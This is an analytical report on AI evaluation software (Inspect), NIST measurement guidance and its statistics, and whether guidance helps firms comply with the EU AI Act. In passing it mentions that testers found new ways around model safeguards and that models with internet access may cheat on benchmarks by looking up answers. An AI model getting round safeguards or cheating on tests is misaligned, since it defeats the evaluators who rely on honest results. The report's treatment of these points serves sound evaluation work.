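A tool can be used regularly without its results affecting whether a company releases a model. The clearest link between test results and release decisions is AISI, which uses Inspect for many of its tests of advanced models and passes its findings to developers. It had tested more than 30 such models by the end of 2025. Beaumont reports that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to get around a model's safeguards across many requests. But skilled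 attackers might have found the same weaknesses with other software, so AISI's staff and its access to the models may have contributed more than Inspect did.

It is hard to tell from developers' release documents whether they used government evaluation software. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results for AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out malicious requests, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Both are in Inspect Evals, but xAI does not say what software it used to run them. For another set of tests, xAI adapted Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic built on Inspect. xAI's audit therefore probably used some of the British code, although the card does not mention it.

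xAI responded to the model's scores on biology and chemistry benchmarks by adding filters that block questions about restricted knowledge. It released the model even though the agent had complied with 30% of AgentHarm's malicious requests, and said it would look at further safeguards. The company's 2025 risk management framework sets release limits for some tests, such as a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. Grok 4.20's rate was 27%. The card gives no such limit for AgentHarm. Inspect can make such results cheaper to obtain, but the company decides how to act on them.

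### Upkeep and the alternatives

Frequent releases suggest that Inspect is actively maintained. The September 2026 version was 0.3.271, and by 23 November the Inspect Evals library needed at least version 0.3.285. A maintainer who signs as Jay said on a discussion forum that AISI had contracted Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, to run the library. The non-profit Generality Labs now runs it, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

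Generality Labs accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report a problem and upload a log that demonstrates it, or keep a test on their own site and list it in a public register. This should reduce the reviewing work, which Abbas and colleagues found heavy because someone had to repeat manual checks whenever a test changed. It also makes users of a listed test depend more on its author to keep it working.

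METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) lists several things that only Vivaria could do in August 2024. It could pause for a human to approve each action, limit an agent's spending, and return to an earlier point in a run to try again with different settings. These features gave METR good reasons to keep Vivaria, although Inspect was better at simple question-and-answer tests and produced logs that users could share with anyone. Inspect has since added human approval and spending limits, and METR is winding down new development of Vivaria. METR is a non-profit with other work to do, and it had little reason to maintain a second framework once Inspect, which is free, could do most of the same things.

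Commercial products such as LangSmith and Langfuse can run tests, as Inspect does, but they also record what an application does so that its developers can debug it and monitor it in service. The clinic company might sensibly use Inspect before launch and a commercial product afterwards. If it chose LangSmith, it could still search those later records with Scout, because Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists LangSmith among the sources the tool can read. Relying on either kind of tool carries a risk, since a commercial supplier can raise its prices or close and a government can cut Inspect's budget. If Inspect lost its funding, others could continue developing the code, but somebody would have to pay the programmers.

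Inspect is not used universally. Two prominent tests of coding agents, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, run on a separate framework called Harbor, so Inspect users need an adapter to run them.

### What would exist without AISI

Evaluation software would certainly exist without Inspect. Before its release, the non-profit EleutherAI, Stanford University and OpenAI had all published frameworks, mainly for questions that a model answers in one go. Apollo and METR had their own software for testing agents. Apollo estimated that some features would take months to build, which suggests that organisations without Inspect would have taken longer and repeated each other's work, but could still have built them.

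AISI's main contribution was probably getting evaluators to use the same software. Apollo chose Inspect partly because it expected others to do the same, which would make tests easier to share. A private framework could have become the common choice in the same way, as Harbor has to some extent. But Apollo might have been warier of relying on a framework from a developer whose models it tests, and a small non-profit would have struggled to answer everyone's questions within hours.

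This also bears on whether public tools crowd out private investment. Inspect displaced two other frameworks, but neither organisation was selling its software, and both could move their engineers to more useful work. METR's work on Hawk is new investment that depends on Inspect. The effect on companies that sell evaluation software is harder to judge, because there is no record of start-ups that never launched.

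### Same software, different scores

Two evaluators who use Inspect can still get very different results from the same model on the same task if they allow different numbers of attempts. The example hacking test in the *Tutorial* gives the agent three attempts and at most 30 messages. An agent with a 40% chance of finding the answer on each attempt would score 40% with one attempt and, if the attempts were independent, 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, with three. Someone who saw only the two scores might think they came from different generations of AI.

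Computing budgets have a similar effect. In mid-2026 AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. An evaluator with a small computing budget could therefore report in good faith that a model was less dangerous than an evaluator with a larger one found it.

Inspect makes such differences easier to find, because an evaluator who receives the log can look up the prompts, tools and limits and run the test again. This only helps if people share their logs. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports that the model solved 53% of the Cybench challenges but does not say how many attempts or tokens it was allowed. Another laboratory could run Cybench from the shared library and still not know whether its own figure was comparable.

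Fixing all the settings in advance would solve this problem, but models respond differently to the same prompt, so a common prompt may favour one of them by accident. Abbas and colleagues compared models without special prompting, for consistency, and accept that this may be unfair to some. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The hospital should test each assistant with the instructions and limits its supplier will use, even if these differ between assistants. An institute worried about cyberattacks should look for the best result a determined attacker could get, by adjusting the prompts and tools for each model and spending at least as much on computing as the attacker would.

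## Whether government guidance makes evaluation results more reliable

Evaluators who use free software must still decide what to test, which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow and what to report. They often make these decisions badly or do not record them. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, explains that many tests of AI systems lack a precise statement of what they measure, some published results have no error bars, and reports often omit details that readers need to judge the results. For example, a developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test only counted correct answers to a set of maths problems.

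NIST and its foreign counterparts have responded with six documents, half of which are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks on language models | Draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Final report, February 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after deployment | Final report, March 2026 |
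| International network's best practice | Automated tests by outside evaluators | Published July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment for one organisation's needs | Draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI help improves people's performance | Draft, 24 November 2026; comments until 22 February 2027 |

### From an objective to a score

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's benchmark draft and adds detail for third-party evaluators. The network brings together government bodies from ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, Britain, the European Union and the United States.

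Suppose the ten-person company with the clinic assistant follows both. It first writes down why it is testing and what it wants to measure, which should be as specific as "how often the assistant sends urgent cases to emergency care" rather than "medical safety". It then looks through public benchmarks, reads some of their questions, and records whether each one measures that behaviour directly or only something related to it. A medical exam tests knowledge, and an assistant could pass it and still offer a patient with chest pain an appointment next week. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST considers automated benchmarks most useful for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less useful for subjective or changing ones. The company may find that no public benchmark suits its purpose before it has paid for any computing.

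The network advises evaluators to grade every model the same way, but to adjust the prompts when measuring the most a model can do. These adjustments can inflate the score. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt would score 80% in the long run. If chance alone typically moves a score by four points, the best of the 20 will score about 87%, and the engineer may report that figure in good faith. The network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things out, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

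That remedy makes the final score less precise. If the company tunes on 150 of its 200 patient messages and keeps 50 for the final test, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, twice as wide as with all 200. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions used for tuning matters more than their share of the total. A small company would probably do best to tune very little and save most of its messages for the test.

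The remaining advice mostly concerns errors that would not be visible in a total score. A model with internet access may look up the answers, so the network recommends switching access off unless the test needs it, and searching the transcripts for cheating. The company hosting a model may be running a degraded version, which an evaluator can detect by comparing early results with the developer's published ones. The network also recommends keeping full records of what the model and the grader did, and having people check a sample of the grader's marks. These human checks could catch the problem with Inspect's default setting, under which a model grades its own answers.

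Careful evaluators in other sciences do similar things, and there is little reason to doubt that these steps help, but they take time and money. The network acknowledges that some evaluators will have to set priorities, but leaves open which steps should come first and whether tests that use less computing are good enough, which are the questions a ten-person company would most want answered.

The network's document also leaves out much of what the company needs. The 200 patient messages are a new test of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The document does not cover tests of that kind, and it does not explain how to write a new test or interpret the results.

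NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a better fit. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and goes through four stages to design an assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. The AI system then goes through "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the clinic assistant, one Event might be the 200 messages and another a week of supervised use by receptionists. Both could supply data on whether the assistant recognises urgent cases.

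The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates private standards work in the United States. Its *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this tailored approach with one-size-fits-all tests. The hospital should learn more about one assistant from a tailored assessment, but it will find two suppliers' results harder to compare. To get both advantages, the hospital will have to design the assessment itself and put every bidder through it.

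### What 80 right answers out of 100 show

NIST's final report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between two quantities that evaluators often report as one, even in careful tests. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, including those nobody has written yet.

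Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no margin of error. But the 100 questions are only a sample of the questions it might face, and another hundred might have been harder or easier. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

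A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 72% to 88%. If evaluators kept drawing fresh sets of 100 questions and calculating an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's generalized accuracy.

Now suppose a second model gets 85 right on a different hundred questions of the same kind. Its standard error is about 3.6 points. To find the uncertainty in the gap between the two models, an evaluator combines the two errors:

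√(4² + 3.6²) ≈ 5.4 points

The gap is therefore 5 points, give or take about 10.5. The second model could be about 15 points better than the first or 5 points worse, so this evidence does not give a buyer good reason to choose it. Each model would have to answer about 440 questions for the margin of error around a five-point gap like this one to exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the evaluator would need about 900 questions per model.

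The hospital's two bids, which scored 94% and 88%, look easier to separate, but a confidence interval can't show which assistant is safer because each supplier wrote its own questions. If each had used 200 questions, the margin of error on the 6-point gap would be 5.6 points, so the interval would just exclude zero. That calculation is valid only if both suppliers drew their questions from the same pool.

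Giving both models the same questions usually helps, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Suppose the second model correctly answers every question the first did, plus five more. If the models were equally good, all five differences would favor the same model about once in 16 times. That is suggestive, but just short of the usual threshold of one in 20. If instead there were 15 questions that only the second model got right and 10 that only the first did, the gap would still be five questions, but the evidence would be much weaker. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a report gives only each model's total.

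Evaluators can also run each question several times. How much this helps depends on why the model fails. With n questions and k runs of each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is

(B + W ÷ k) ÷ n

where B measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and W how much its results vary when it repeats the same question. If the model always fails the same 20 questions, W is zero and further runs add nothing. If it has an 80% chance on every question, B is zero, and five runs cut the margin of error from about 8 points to 3.5.

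Both patterns occur in practice. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the statistical work, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged about 83% on two of the tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more between questions. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would do better to add questions to the table task but repeat runs of the logic task.

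Keller and colleagues estimate such differences with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical method that few AI evaluators use. It estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. In simplified form,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that the model answers the question correctly. A model with an ability of 1.4 would get about 80% of average questions right (those with a difficulty of zero), but only about 35% of questions with a difficulty of 2.

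This helps with the comparison of 80 and 85. If the second model's questions were easier, the mixed model can correct for that, provided enough other models have answered questions from both sets. It can also make an interval narrower. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with less uncertainty. The questions that models found hard were often not the ones the question writers had labelled hard. People and models may struggle with different things, or some of the labels may be wrong, so the evaluator can use the difficulty estimates to choose which questions to recheck.

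The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across questions. The method also needs plenty of data, because a company that runs one model once on each question cannot tell whether a wrong answer reflects a hard question or chance. Most small companies would gain more from reporting an ordinary confidence interval, which takes one line of arithmetic.

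An interval of this kind shows only how much a score might change with another sample of similar questions. It does not account for more basic errors, such as questions that differ from what patients ask, answers that leaked into the training data, or a grader that passes dangerous advice. Testing on 10,000 badly chosen questions would give the company a very precise estimate, but it would not measure what the hospital needs to know.

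Sampling error is a bigger problem for studies of uplift, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help, because recruiting participants costs much more than adding test questions. Suppose 40 people attempt a laboratory task with a model and 60% succeed, while 40 others use only internet search and 50% succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points, so the result would not rule out that the model lowered the success rate. Keller, Steed and Bergman listed uplift in realistic biology work among the open questions in AI measurement, and NIST is now consulting on how to evaluate it.

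### What critics wanted NIST to add

NIST's benchmark draft attracted two detailed criticisms on the last day for comments. Both concern what evaluators choose to measure, which statistics cannot fix.

Researchers at Princeton University argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that accuracy is a poor guide to whether an AI agent is reliable. For example, two agents might each complete 80% of a clinic's bookings correctly. If one always fails when a patient wants to move two appointments at once, the clinic can send those requests to a receptionist and let the agent handle the rest unsupervised. If the other fails at random, the clinic cannot know which bookings to check, so that agent is not much use without supervision.

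The Princeton researchers divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent does the same thing each time, whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded request, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They measured these in 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The agents often handled technical faults well but could fail when someone phrased the same instruction differently. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a year old, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

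They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which is reasonable if the evaluator only wants an average. By the formula above, asking 500 different questions once each always gives an average at least as precise as asking 100 questions five times each. But asking once can never show whether a failure would happen again. An evaluator deciding whether an agent can work alone should therefore accept a less precise average and repeat the tasks. NIST's statistical report already offers a way to measure inconsistency on question-and-answer tests, though it does not address how much harm a failure does.

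The other criticism came from 18 civil rights and civil society groups. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they ask for explicit tests of discrimination. The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers towards different houses according to race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure, and that even a well-run test can miss serious harms if nobody considers civil rights at that stage. It also found that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect such steering.

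The groups want evaluators to look for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a system responds differently to people who are alike except for a characteristic such as race. The clinic company could test for this by sending the same message under different patients' names. Disparate impact means a system produces worse outcomes for one group even though it applies the same rule to everyone. For example, an assistant that offers only online appointments might disadvantage older patients. Disparate impact is harder to test for because the company needs data on real patients or a realistic substitute.

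NFHA's trial also supports some of the draft's practical advice. People who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The trial also showed that the whole test stops working if a provider withdraws the grading model, and the letter recommends that evaluators plan for replacing it.

The groups ask NIST to "require" monitoring after release and reports broken down by protected group, but the draft is voluntary and cannot require either. NIST could still recommend discrimination tests for uses such as housing and health care. The recommendation would take little work to write, and a firm that had not considered discrimination would find it harder to claim that it had followed the guidance.

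By early December 2026, NIST had not published a reply to these comments or a revised draft. When it opened the consultation, NIST said it did not plan to publish the feedback, although the public might be able to obtain it under disclosure rules. Outsiders therefore know about these criticisms mainly because the critics published them. NIST has said only that it may release comments on its August draft on tailored assessments. At ISO, by contrast, the working group must deal with each comment that national members submit.

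Later documents cover some of the same ground, but there is no sign that the comments caused this. The network's July document refers evaluators of agents to the Princeton group's research and recommends several runs per question. That research was already public, so the network could have found it without the comment. The document also uses a hiring tool to show how a firm's objectives affect a test, but it discusses only whether the tool misses strong candidates or lets weak ones through, not whether it treats groups differently. NIST's report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers monitoring AI systems after deployment, which the civil rights groups also wanted. But the report is dated March, the month the groups sent their letter, so it can hardly be a response.

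### Whether testing practice has changed

Other governments quickly took up the main ideas in NIST's draft. The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices two weeks after the draft came out. NIST is a member and helped to shape the list, so this is weaker support than it appears. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the consensus reflects many of NIST's own efforts. The agreement shows that government testers have similar ideas about good practice, but not that anyone's results have become more reliable.

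Nobody appears to have compared evaluation reports from before and after the draft. xAI's report on Grok 4.20 gave a score on hacking challenges without the number of attempts, but one report cannot show a trend. A company that did report its attempts might have done so even without the draft.

A 2026 report on evaluating AI standards, written by Julia Lane of New York University and published by NIST, sets out a method for answering this sort of question. According to an earlier version, Lane (2025), NIST had approved the text in November 2024 as a draft for public comment. NIST eventually issued it as a contractor's report, with a notice that the contents do not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

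Lane starts from a "theory of change", which is an account of how a piece of work should lead to its goal. Its five parts are inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals. The people who develop a standard control the first three and can only hope to influence the outcomes and goals. Writing the theory down in advance shows them what data to collect and, if the standard fails, where it failed. Lane designed the method for standards written by standards bodies and points out that nobody has yet applied it to standards of any kind, although development economists and medical researchers routinely use similar methods.

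The method also applies to the benchmark draft, even though the draft is guidance and not a standard. The inputs are NIST staff's time and their experience testing models. The activities are drafting and consultation, and the output is the document. The intended outcomes are that evaluators state what they are measuring, keep their tuning questions separate, record their settings and report uncertainty. If they do, other people should be able to repeat their results, and buyers such as the hospital should make better choices, which is the goal. So far there is public evidence only for the inputs, activities and output.

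Lane measures an outcome by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the standard. Suppose 20% of evaluation reports on language models included confidence intervals in 2025 and 50% do in 2027. Suppose also that the share rose from 20% to 40% in reports on image generators, which NIST's draft does not cover, because academic reviewers had begun to ask for intervals. On that comparison, the draft would account for only 10 points of the 30-point rise for language models.

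Even that figure would be open to doubt, because the two kinds of report might have changed at different rates without the draft. The draft is free, so some people who test image generators might also follow it, and the comparison would then understate its effect. Comparing firms that follow the guidance with firms that do not could overstate the effect, for the same reason that comparisons of certified and uncertified firms mislead.

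Counting confidence intervals might also measure the wrong thing, since a firm can add an interval to a score on leaked questions. A better test of reliability would be for an outside team to give the same model fresh questions of the same kind and check whether the new score agrees with the original, within the uncertainty the firm reported.

NIST could build a randomised trial around that measure. It might recruit 60 small companies that are about to test a product, choose 30 at random to receive help with applying the guideline, and have an outside team repeat all 60 tests. Choosing at random would prevent careful firms from selecting themselves for help. But if the outside team confirmed 70% of the results from companies that had help and 50% of the others, the gap would be 20 points, give or take about 24. NIST would need more companies, or a larger effect, to be confident that the guideline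 worked.

Lane warns that randomised trials can be very expensive and recommends a feasibility study first. Studies of existing data cost much less. For benchmarks, developers' old reports are still available, and researchers could score them against the draft's advice. The uplift guideline offers a better opportunity. It is still open for comment, so NIST could record how researchers run and report uplift studies before a final version influences them.

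## Whether clear guidance helps firms comply

A company that has tested its product well may still not know what the law requires. Suppose the ten-person company sells its clinic assistant in the EU. The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that triage emergency patients. The assistant books appointments, but it also sends patients with chest pain to emergency care, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is triage.

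Guidance can help the company in two ways. It can settle whether the duty applies, and it can make the duty cheaper to meet.

### Certainty and cost

Suppose compliance would cost the company €100,000 and the fine for ignoring the duty is €500,000. The company thinks there is a 40% chance that the duty applies and, if it does, a 30% chance that the authorities would catch a violation. Its expected fine is

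0.40 × 0.30 × €500,000 = €60,000

A company that cared only about money would therefore not comply. If an official example showed that the duty applied to assistants like this one, the expected fine would rise to €150,000 and the company would comply. A free template that halved the cost of compliance to €50,000 would also be enough, because the expected fine is already €60,000.

Clear examples and the template have different side effects. If 40 of 100 companies in this position have the duty, clear examples would lead those 40 to comply, at a total cost of €4 million, and the other 60 would spend nothing. With only the template, all 100 would comply, for €5 million, and 60 of them would be wasting their money. With both, only the 40 with the duty would comply, for €2 million.

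Enforcement still matters. If the chance of catching a violation fell to 15%, certainty alone would raise the expected fine to only €75,000, less than the full cost of compliance. The template alone would reduce that cost to €50,000, but the expected fine would be only €30,000. The company would comply only if it had both certainty and the template. If nobody enforced the law, neither would help unless the company had another reason to comply, such as a hospital that would not buy from it otherwise.

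### When unclear law causes too much compliance

Uncertainty can also lead firms to comply unnecessarily. A company that thought the duty 80% likely to apply would face an expected fine of €120,000 and would comply, though the duty might not apply. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, analyses a subtler version of the problem, in which everyone knows that a duty exists but not how much care it requires. They published an article on the subject, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, in 1986.

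Suppose the law requires "reasonable" testing and a firm that tests too little must pay for all the harm its product does. The clinic company can choose light, thorough or exhaustive testing. The table shows its expected total bill, in thousands of euros, if courts find light testing inadequate 90% of the time, thorough testing 60% and exhaustive testing 10%.

| Testing | Cost | Expected harm | Bill if the law clearly requires thorough testing | Bill if the law is vague and every case reaches court | Bill if the law is vague and one case in four reaches court |
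|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 200 | 220 | 200 | 65 |
| Thorough | 60 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 75 |
| Exhaustive | 100 | 80 | 100 | 108 | 102 |

Thorough testing is best for society because it has the lowest combined cost and harm, at €160,000. A company facing a clear rule would choose it. If the rule is vague and every case reaches court, the company does better with exhaustive testing, which costs €40,000 more than thorough testing but prevents only €20,000 more harm. If only one case in four reaches court, the company does best with light testing. Even then, a clear rule would lead it to choose thorough testing, because its total bill would be €60,000, compared with €70,000 for light testing.

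In Craswell and Calfee's notation, *x* is how risky the firm's behaviour is, *L(x)* is the expected harm, and *F(x)* is the chance that a court finds the behaviour too risky. At the level of risk that is best for society, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x)] × L′(x) − F′(x) × L(x)

Uncertainty about how courts will judge a firm's care has two opposing effects. A firm that takes less care may never have to pay for the extra harm, which tempts it to do too little. But taking less care also raises its chance of having to pay for all the harm, which pushes it to do too much. Whether the firm ends up taking too little or too much care depends on which effect is larger, and the two need not cancel out even if courts err equally often in both directions. If a firm has to pay only for the extra harm that its carelessness caused, the second effect disappears and uncertainty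 leads only to too little care.

Guidance that removed most of the doubt would probably lead firms to do slightly more than the law demands, because a little extra spending would then make them almost safe from liability. This seems a small drawback. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article that takes a different approach, concludes that less uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions and also leaves them better off. Baker and Raskolnikov use a similar argument in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large companies sometimes lobby for clear rules even when those rules are less favourable to them.

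### Trials in data protection, tax and workplace safety

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can measure whether guidance has helped firms meet them. Researchers have run randomised trials of guidance in other areas of law.

The largest effect comes from data protection. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, identified German websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses. A German court had held that this broke privacy law. The researchers wrote to most of the 4,594 owners and left a random control group alone. After two months and one reminder, 56.6% of the owners contacted had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

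The wording of the message made a big difference. Before the reminder went out, about 30% of owners who received a message about visitors' privacy had acted on it, compared with 43% of those told that their site broke the EU's data protection law and 50% of those also told about the fines. These results fit the model well, because the fix cost almost nothing and owners needed only to learn that they had a duty and could face a penalty. Many had been unaware of the issue, and about a fifth of those who answered a later survey had not known that their site used Google Analytics.

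Every message also linked to a free website where owners could check whether their fix had worked. About 47% of the owners apparently used it, and a quarter of the sites that became compliant did so within about three minutes of the first check. But because every message included the link, the trial could not isolate the checking tool's effect. More than a third of the owners who complied did so by removing Google Analytics. Some may not have needed it, but others may have given up a useful and lawful tool because removing it was simpler than configuring it. A company unsure about the AI Act might likewise drop the feature that recognises urgent messages, which could leave patients worse off.

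The trial is only a rough guide to the effect of a regulator's general guidelines. The senders were researchers and a private citizen, and they told each owner about a specific fault on their site, whereas firms given general guidelines have to find their own faults.

De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (2020, *How to Improve Tax Compliance*) worked with Belgium's tax authority to make compliance easier by shortening its letters and highlighting the required action. Among people who had missed the deadline, the simpler reminder raised tax filing by 8% and payment by 23% compared with the old letter. Spelling out the penalties often produced a further increase of about the same size. Appeals to social norms or to the value of public services did not help and sometimes reduced compliance.

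The Belgian taxpayers already knew that they owed tax, so the simpler letter mainly saved them effort. Most of its effect faded as the tax authority turned to bailiffs and other enforcement, which made nearly everyone pay in the end. The letter was still worth sending, because it cost about €80,000 and could have saved an estimated €5.4 million in enforcement costs. However, these taxpayers were individuals with a single bill to pay, and an AI company has to do much more to comply.

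Advice did less well in a Norwegian trial that is closer to what the AI Act asks of firms, because it concerned how organisations manage risk. Researchers randomly assigned 96 municipalities' home-care services to an inspection, a half-day workshop with labour inspectors, or neither. *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* (Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues, 2022) reports that, after an inspection, 97% of managers said they had improved working conditions or soon would, compared with 78% after a workshop and 81% with neither. Participants had rated the workshops almost as useful as the inspections, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.1, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge a government help service.

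The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from workshops. With 36 managers in the workshop group and 52 in the control group, the margin of error on the difference is at least 17 percentage points. The inspections also included guidance as well as a threat. Inspectors went through a checklist, found violations in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited, and told each service what to fix. The workshops dealt with the problems managers brought, so a manager who had overlooked a duty might not have asked about it. The researchers had also planned to test an online risk-assessment tool, which would have been the closest parallel to the EU's web tools for AI, but they dropped it when too few municipalities joined.

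*Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) found that neither inspections nor workshops were followed by a significant change in employees' health or sick leave, which the law was ultimately meant to improve. Many employees never answered or dropped out, and the pandemic began during the follow-up, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The wider evidence on inspections is more favourable. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled many studies and found that inspected workplaces had 25% fewer injuries than others, with a plausible range from 3% to 43%.

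Free advice also helps only the firms that take it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) offers employers free safety consultations. In *Using behavioral insights to market workplace safety program*, Juras, Gorman and Klerman tested marketing that made these consultations easier to book, and demand did not rise. *Letters to Firms Increase their Requests for Free Workplace Health and Safety* reports that requests did rise when OSHA wrote to workplaces with high injury rates, warning that it might inspect them and offering the smaller ones a consultation. The two groups of employers differed, so the comparison is not a clean test, but the result is what the model would predict, since a firm that expects no inspection has little reason to spend a day with an adviser.

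### What the EU offers

The EU helps firms work out whether a duty under the AI Act applies to them and how to meet it, but much of this help has arrived late.

| Help | Date | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance Checker and Service Desk | 8 October 2025 | In stages from February 2025 |
| Draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 19 May 2026; due 2 February 2026 | Originally 2 August 2026; now December 2027 or August 2028 |
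| Guidelines on transparency | 20 July 2026 | Mostly 2 August 2026 |
| Checklist for Commitment 8 of the general-purpose AI code | 28 October 2026 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

Users of the Compliance Checker answer a series of questions and then get a list of the articles of the Act that probably apply. The law firm ZwillGen tried it for *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) and found that it worked well for a user who already understood how the Act classified the product. But users had to decide for themselves whether they were a "provider" or a "deployer" (roughly, whether they supply the system or use it) and whether they had a general-purpose model or a system. ZwillGen's clients need the most help with these questions.

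One screen listed five features from the Act's definition of AI and asked users to tick the ones their system had. The checker apparently treated a system as AI only if the user ticked all five, and the explanations beside them mostly repeated the official text. A cautious user might tick every box and take on duties that do not apply, while a less cautious one might leave a box empty and conclude that the Act is irrelevant.

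The checker saves time but does little about the model's 40%. If the clinic company is unsure whether its assistant performs triage, it has to guess, and the checker returns an official-looking answer based on the guess. ZwillGen tested the checker within a month of its launch, and the Commission may have improved it since. The Service Desk should be more useful for hard cases, because the company can describe its product to a person. ZwillGen recommends using the checker to find the right articles and then asking the desk or a lawyer about the specific case.

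Official examples could reduce the uncertainty. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists two sets of guidelines it has issued, on the practices the Act bans and on what counts as an AI system. The guidelines on high-risk systems matter more to ordinary businesses. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. Three separate parts cover general principles, AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and the Act's list of sensitive uses, from recruitment to policing, so that firms can read only what they need.

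The draft also covers exceptions to the high-risk duties. A system on the list of sensitive uses is exempt if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify. The clinic company could argue that moving appointments is a narrow procedural task, but this would be harder to argue for spotting emergencies. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a provider relying on the exception must record its reasons before putting the system on the market and must also register it.

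Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked guidance and standards, and that the missed deadline helped speed up the law that postponed the high-risk duties. The lobbying shows that firms wanted clearer rules, but it is weak evidence that clearer rules would have made them comply, since a pause also saves them money.

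The guidelines were apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission extended the consultation on them by a month, to 23 July, and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The high-risk duties are now at least a year away, so firms can still plan around the final version if the Commission adopts it on time.

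Firms had much less time to use the transparency guidelines. These explain duties that help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, which matters directly to a company whose assistant talks to patients. The Commission published them 13 days before the duties began to apply, as Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. A company that had waited for them would have had under two weeks to change its product. One that had not waited would already have paid for its own legal advice, so the guidelines would have come too late to save it that expense.

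### The checklist for large developers

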